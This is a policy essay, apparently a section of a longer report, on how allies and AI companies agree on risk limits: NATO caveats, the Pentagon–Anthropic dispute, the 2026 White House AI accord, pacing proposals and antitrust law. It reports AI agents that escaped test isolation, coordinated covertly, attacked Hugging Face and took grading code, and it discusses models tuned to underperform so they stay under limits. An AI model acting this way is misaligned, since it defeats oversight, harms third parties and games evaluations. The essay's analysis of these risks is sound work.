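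There was little evidence that caveats had done harm. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said they were "holding us back", but NATO officials said they had not been a problem when the drones entered Poland. Rutte also rejected calls to shoot down every Russian plane that enters allied airspace, saying the allies should first be certain the plane is a threat. That is also a risk judgment, and members could easily disagree about how certain they have to be.

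Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Tidey that the threat from Russia gave the allies a better chance of reducing caveats than they had in 2006. But he called the idea that caveats could soon disappear "far-fetched". He thinks governments keep control of these decisions because their own citizens may die or kill in NATO's name.

### Weapons that only some allies have given up

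Some national limits come from treaties that only some allies belong to. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which may kill civilians long after a war. Until late 2025, every NATO member except the United States belonged to it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then withdrew, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, leaving 26 allies in the convention. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so allies facing the same threat can evidently reach different conclusions about these mines.

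The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. After Lithuania left in March 2025, 23 of the 32 NATO allies were members. The non-members include the United States, Turkey and Poland.

The cluster munitions convention can cause trouble in joint operations because it forbids members to help anyone else use these weapons. A strict reading could keep a Canadian officer from working in an American-led headquarters. Article 21 removes most of the difficulty by letting members take part in military operations with countries that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use, acquire or transfer them itself, or expressly ask for them when the choice of weapon is exclusively its own. It must also tell its partners about its obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

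If a Norwegian patrol comes under fire, it can request air support from an American jet and leave the choice of weapon to the Americans. It could not request cluster bombs if Norway alone controlled that choice. This clause lets the two armies keep working together, but it also leaves a wide gap, since hardly any country has exclusive control in a joint headquarters. The Ottawa Convention has no comparable clause. Several allies, including Canada and the UK, instead declared that merely taking part in joint operations would not break its ban.

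A clause like Article 21 could help allies that disagree about AI. A country could forbid its own forces to use an autonomous weapon and still let them serve beside forces that have one. Such a clause is harder to apply to software that produces information. A bomb comes from one country's aircraft, but a single map in a NATO headquarters may combine the results of several countries' models. An officer may be unable to use the map without relying on a model that their government rejects.

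### What NATO has agreed about AI

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, committed members to six principles of responsible use. Each principle leaves much of the decision to the individual country.

| Principle | What the members promise | What each country still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law | Its own laws and which treaties it joins |
| Responsibility and accountability | To use judgment and keep people responsible | How closely a person has to supervise the system |
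| Explainability and traceability | To make systems suitably understandable | How much explanation an officer needs before acting |
| Reliability | To define a system's uses and test it for them | What failure rate it will accept |
| Governability | To be able to notice unintended effects and switch a system off | Who may switch it off and how quickly |
| Bias mitigation | To reduce unintended bias | How much bias may remain |

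Two allies can therefore both follow the principles even if only one of them requires an officer to approve each target.

The revised strategy of July 2024 took account of generative AI and called for a shared network for testing AI and checking that it works as intended. NATO had also set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members from across the alliance. In February 2023, the board began a certification standard, which it planned to finish that year, to help countries and companies check their projects against the principles. None of this work set a common limit on the probability or size of harm.

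A certificate could still be useful to countries with different limits if it gives the system's error rate and describes the test. Suppose a system that identifies vehicles mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in 1% of tests. One ally accepts up to 2% and another only 0.5%. With the error rate and test description, the first ally can use the system and the second can decline. If the certificate only records that the system passed, the second ally has to test it again or accept a limit looser than its own.

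### When two national models disagree

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a problem that the six principles do not solve. In his hypothetical case, reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, two members each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities, then send a NATO commander contradictory intelligence reports. The commander has to decide which report to use and how far to trust it.

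A commander who knew each model's error rates could combine their reports. In an example with invented figures, the commander thinks there is an even chance that a tank unit is hiding in a forest. The first model detects 90% of such units and raises a false alarm in 20% of empty forests. The second detects 60% and raises a false alarm in 5%. The first reports tanks and the second reports none. If the models make their errors independently, they would give this pair of reports 36% of the time when a unit is there (0.9 × 0.4) and 19% of the time when the forest is empty (0.2 × 0.95). The chance that the tanks are there is therefore 36 / (36 + 19), or about 65%.

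The commander can do this calculation only if the two countries have agreed to document each model's training data, because models trained on the same commercial images may miss the same things. They must also agree on comparable tests, since a model with a 90% detection rate on clear summer images could be worse than one with a 60% rate on images of snow. Finally, they must agree to use the same confidence scale in their reports, because one country's "high confidence" might mean 70% and another's 95%.

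The countries can keep different risk tolerances. At 65%, one ally might move its troops while another waits for 90%, and both could send a drone to look. As with the safety institutes' joint tests, they would know that they disagreed about how much risk to accept, not about the evidence.

Lynch wants common standards for how countries train and document models and how they label reports made with AI. He also wants the allies to agree on how much confidence each situation requires. This will probably be the hardest part to standardize, because how sure a commander must be before acting depends on risk tolerance as well as measurement. NATO could agree on a common scale for confidence and let members record their own cutoffs as reservations.

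Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether allies can agree on standards before the technology outpaces them. The United States already uses AI to produce this kind of intelligence, but some other allies are still considering basic questions about its use. Allies without a system may find it hard to judge a draft standard, and those with a working system will be reluctant to rebuild it to comply.

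### A supplier with its own limits

Militaries also depend on companies, which may have their own limits. In 2026, the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic over two uses of its model Claude.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off.

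That fall, the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. But he argued that current models were too unreliable to control them, and said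 the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. Better test results could settle the argument about reliability but not the one about surveillance.

The department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to giving a company any say in the matter. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

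If both sides described their aims accurately, they largely agreed on what the military should do with Claude for now. They disagreed about who could change that later. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. This would have worked like a national caveat that requires an officer to call their government for approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

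On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

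The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, when Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here". Anthropic received the formal letter that same day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter covered only work done directly under contracts with the department, much less than Hegseth had announced. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

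Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court noted that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery and that the department tested every new model before using it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's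 demands. The case was still open in November.

So far, the department has replaced Anthropic, the strict party, and kept its own rule. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included safeguards, which may mean that Anthropic's position had some influence. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he is not a neutral judge. Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not restore the old arrangement, because the California court also held that the department may choose its own suppliers.

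Anthropic had less power than a NATO member that puts a caveat on the use of its troops. The member can take its soldiers home, and the alliance cannot easily replace them. Anthropic could not recall a model it had delivered, so it could only refuse to supply the next one. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If the other leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to bargain or use weaker models.

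The government was more accommodating when Anthropic had a product that was hard to replace. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it. A supplier may therefore be able to maintain its limits for about as long as it keeps its technical lead, which for Mythos lasted weeks.

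### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Countries that share no alliance have also been trying to agree on autonomous weapons. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that are especially cruel or indiscriminate, took up the subject in 2013. They also decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules.

Experts have two years to write a text on autonomous weapons, but the members did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) treats the result as a delay and reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations among the 128 countries. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American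 opposition. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

This is close to what Underdal's law predicts for countries with no agreement in place. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where countries vote, had backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia opposed. But its resolutions are not binding, and the majority could not force a decision in a forum that requires consensus.

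Reservations would help less in the UN talks on autonomous weapons than they do in NATO. An ally that rejects part of a standard still brings troops and equipment to a joint operation. In the UN talks, each country mainly wants to restrain the others' weapons, so a treaty that let Russia exempt its own would give its neighbors almost no protection.

The countries that want a ban could instead write a treaty without the rest. Supporters of the mine and cluster munitions bans did this after talks under this UN convention failed to produce those bans. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would leave two of the most important military powers free to build them, but it might still discourage other countries from buying them. Any NATO members that joined would probably need a clause like Article 21 to keep operating beside American forces.

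## The 2026 US accord and the companies' talks on slowing AI

In 2026, the US companies that build the most capable AI models tried to agree on limits among themselves. Unlike NATO's members, they are competitors, and agreeing on some of the limits they wanted to discuss might have been illegal. By December, they had agreed on how each company should supervise its own models, but not on how much risk a model may pose or how fast models should improve.

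### From a staff statement to a plan for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could improve faster than people learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down. They addressed the government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

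Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has distanced the company from calls for a slowdown. Zhao's and Zuckerberg's positions are compatible, since someone can want the option to slow down without wanting to use it yet. But they may show that risk appetites differ within a company, and a negotiator mostly hears the chief executive's view.

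The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI reported that five agents had also run commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

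In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian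 ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and asked governments to require them at other companies. Starting with evaluators makes sense because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Evaluators would also be much less of a burden on Anthropic than slowing down alone.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that researchers can learn about these problems from current models, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This argument only works if companies use the time for safety research. If they spent it preparing larger training runs, they would have more capable models without understanding them any better.

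Leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company also publicly supported slowing down. Such support requires little of a company until it holds something back. OpenAI did so in late September, when it halted the release of a new model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues report.

### What the accord requires

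On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company promises | What it still decides for itself |
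|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Which results are bad enough to stop a model |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | What counts as a problem |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Whom to hire |
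| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | How much remaining risk to accept |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

The accord apparently contains no risk, capability or compute threshold. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which describes the text in detail, mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but no level of capability, or probability or size of harm, at which a company must hold a model back. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul pledge, which called for published thresholds.

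The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI agents at each of two companies make a total of 500 attempts a month to enter systems they should stay out of. One company designs its monitoring to catch 99% of these attempts, and the other 80%. If the monitoring works as designed, both companies pass their audits, although the first misses 5 attempts a month and the second misses 100. A common minimum of 95% would require the second company to reduce its misses to 25 or fewer.

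Audits could still help companies agree on such a floor. If both auditors measured missed attempts the same way and published the results, the two companies would know how far apart they were. But under the accord, the reports go to each company's board, and none of the four layers requires publication.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it has no enforcement mechanism. Lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face attack in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If courts accept this argument, a company that tolerates more risk would at least have to pay for more of the resulting damage.

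A separate federal framework does use thresholds, but the government has not published them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a June order lets the government classify the tests that determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to score just below the limit, but companies cannot easily adopt the limit as their common threshold without knowing what it is.

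### Whether the companies could have agreed on more

Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the accord and circulated the draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped gather support. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

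The accord does not limit the pace of AI. Amodei had called for such limits, while Zuckerberg had kept Meta away from those calls. The outcome fits Underdal's law, which predicts that a voluntary agreement will go only as far as its least enthusiastic member wants. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", so the two may have disagreed less about the accord than about what should follow it.

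There are other explanations for the missing threshold. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, which was hardly enough time to define a common test for cyberattacks, regardless of how much risk each would accept. Trump may also have been harder to persuade than Meta. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, so he might not have signed a stricter text.

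Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but their companies did not sign it. If they found even this text too demanding, the signers agreed to more than the least strict company there would accept. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul pledge, though, so they evidently do not object to every written safety commitment.

An agreement on procedure was therefore probably the most that all six companies and the president would accept that week. But within about two months, the same companies agreed to deadlines that the September text had left out.

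### Deadlines and an industry regulator

In October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It soon told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, had led the Defense Department's talks with Anthropic.

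The task force and the six companies then agreed on the first deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
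| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to be audited against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so each company can set its own minimum. The companies would have a common minimum only if they used their regular meetings to agree on one.

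One proposal goes further and would create an industry standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, nonprofit organization that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

This model is most useful for a risk threshold because membership is effectively compulsory: brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. In the four-organization example, the strictest limit achieved little once the laxest member left. Under a body like FINRA, that member could leave only by giving up much of its business. Such a body could also update its tests without waiting for a new law, which would help when AI models pass a test within months.

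The main danger is that members might persuade their own regulator to be lenient. FINRA has some protection against this because a federal agency supervises it and its board includes people from outside the industry. An AI body would need similar protection, especially if only a few companies knew enough about the models to write the rules.

By early December, the proposal had apparently not produced an organization with power over AI companies. The accord provides only for meetings, and none of the published deadlines concerns a new body. Making membership compulsory would probably require a law, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked on AI.

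### Proposals to limit progress

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The first three would help outsiders learn how dangerous a model is, while the last two would impose restrictions on companies' actions that the accord avoids.

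A speed limit gives safety research more time but eventually allows a dangerous model, which a risk threshold can stop however slowly its developer built it. Suppose, with invented figures, that models gain ten points of ability a month while safeguards improve enough to handle four, so the gap grows by six points a month. A speed limit of four points a month would keep the gap from growing but would not close it, so a company already behind on safety would also need a threshold or a longer pause.

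Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If a new model arrived every eight weeks, the newest one would be unavailable for that research a quarter of the time.

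The six-week training delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

To see how a six-week delay can have such a small effect, suppose Anthropic would develop a dangerous capability on day 100, a second company on day 103 and a third on day 120.

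| Who delays by 42 days | When the capability first appears |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 100 |
| Anthropic | Day 103 |
| Anthropic and the second company | Day 120 |
| All three | Day 142 |

If only the leading company waits, the delay gains just the three days until the next company catches up. Gaining the full six weeks would require all three companies to wait. Smaller experiments, which Anthropic is continuing, could reduce the effect further.

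But the delay can be worthwhile even if it hardly changes that date. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve its own security and alignment, which would reduce the risk from its next model whatever its rivals do. Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's practices. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This resembles the California effect, with skilled workers in place of a large market. However, the evidence is Amodei's own experience. He also concedes that staying in the lead, which makes Anthropic's example more influential, speeds up the field.

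OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after companies had shown that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

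Like any limit that needs unanimous consent, these limits would favor the most cautious company if they stayed in force until everyone agreed to raise them, and the least cautious if they expired unless everyone agreed to renew them. Companies could avoid both outcomes by letting outside evaluators decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Measuring progress by how well a model predicts text

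The companies would also need a way to measure how far AI has advanced. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

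Perplexity has some advantages over the tests that Anterola and colleagues wanted to use. Models can pass the hardest hacking test within months, but their perplexity can keep falling slightly as they get better at predicting text. Developers already measure perplexity during training, so they could tell that a model was approaching a limit before they finished it.

The measure does seem to show the recent acceleration. In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

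Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For instance, two models might predict text equally well even if only one can finish a week-long programming project. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to do slightly worse on the kind of text in the test so that it stays under a limit.

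Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could build a more dangerous model without changing its perplexity. The limit might even favor a riskier method, since rewards give a model an incentive to find out how the scoring works, which OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face.

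Companies would also have difficulty comparing their figures, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, and another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 5. The first needs 250 × log₂ 4, or 500 bits, to encode the passage, and the second needs 200 × log₂ 5, or about 464. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity. Companies could solve this by reporting bits per character, but they would also have to use the same text, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to competitors.

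Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even small models of the time. By this measure AI passed human ability years ago, long before it could do most human work. The companies would have to base their limits on what models at each perplexity level can do, so they would still need tests of dangerous abilities.

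These objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit, but it could still serve as an early warning. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar role for compute thresholds. An independent evaluator could measure every model's perplexity on the same secret text, then run more thorough tests on those that improved unusually fast. This filter could miss models that improved through reinforcement learning, so the evaluator would have to test those too.

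### Whether the companies may legally slow down together

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output much like one to fix prices. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

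The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because companies may legally hold the same opinion and say so. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own to support a claim that they made an agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay, which it announced as its own decision, is therefore legally much safer than a joint promise by several companies to delay.

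An agreement among competitors may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they justified a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes them careless.

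Joint safety standards usually carry less legal risk, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. This may be another reason the accord covers audits and board committees but does not limit what companies may release. Even a company that wanted a strict common threshold might have hesitated to sign one with its competitors.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Each may be right about part of the work. Companies can compare tests of dangerous abilities without discussing when they will release products, but they can hardly negotiate a joint slowdown without discussing release dates.

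A waiver could also protect discussions that have little to do with safety. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, could provide some of this guidance. That would help companies predict what the agency would challenge, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

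If Congress set the limits, the companies would not need an agreement with one another, so the legislation Amodei outlined in November avoids much of the antitrust problem raised by OpenAI's proposal for an agreement among companies. But legislation needs the support of a divided Congress and a president who opposes strict rules. A voluntary agreement is easier to reach but also easier to challenge in court.

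### Objections from smaller developers, Nvidia and the White House

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the companies behind the slowdown of acting as a cartel. A slowdown could protect the leading companies. If they agreed not to release better models for six months, each could keep charging for its current model without fear that a rival would surpass it. The accusation would be less convincing if outside evaluators set the limit, if the limit applied only to models that had failed a safety test, or if the companies did not discuss prices or customers in the talks.

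David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or using regulation to serve its own interests. Rules can favor large companies even if the people who write them sincerely want safety. A $5 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it costs one with $50 million 10%. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by requiring the audit only for models that reach a capability threshold, although a small company that built such a model would still pay the full cost.

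The worry about capture also applies to the government's own framework. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed it. Smaller and open-source developers fear that such frameworks will entrench the dominant firms. If a threshold is secret, a small company cannot prepare for it or easily show that it is unfair.

Basu reports that Sacks responded quite differently to the accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility". His response is consistent with his earlier criticism, because a voluntary accord puts no legal burden on smaller competitors. It also suggests that the White House would resist the laws in Amodei's proposal, even though it helped produce the accord.

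Nvidia signed the accord but disagrees with those who want to slow AI down. Huang said at the White House that there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety, according to Duball. This is true of some work, since better monitoring can make a product safer and more useful. It is less convincing when a company must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another month. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Its support matters more for a limit on computation than for a limit on a particular model, because a limit on computation would be hard to enforce without records of who has the chips.

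### Developers outside the talks

The US companies' talks leave out Chinese developers, which make the best models with downloadable weights. These models are some months behind the leading American ones. If the lead were six months and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, a two-month pause by all the US companies would cut it to four months, and a six-month pause would eliminate it.

A pause might slow the Chinese developers too, if part of their progress comes from copying American methods or training on the output of American models. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks agreement with China. Those controls could reduce how much ground the US companies lose to Chinese developers during a pause, but they may also make China less willing to agree to one.

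The US government has given China little reason to expect a joint slowdown. The two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, but Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump said days later that he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". A country that expects to stay ahead has less to gain from a common limit than one that fears falling behind. If the US lead shrank, the United States might want an agreement more and China less.

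Downloadable models also limit how much the US companies can reduce misuse. Criminals can switch to these models, and companies with marginal-risk clauses may then loosen their own safeguards. A slowdown would still give defenders time to fix flaws before a downloadable model can help with a serious cyberattack. It could also reduce the risk of another incident like the Hugging Face attack.
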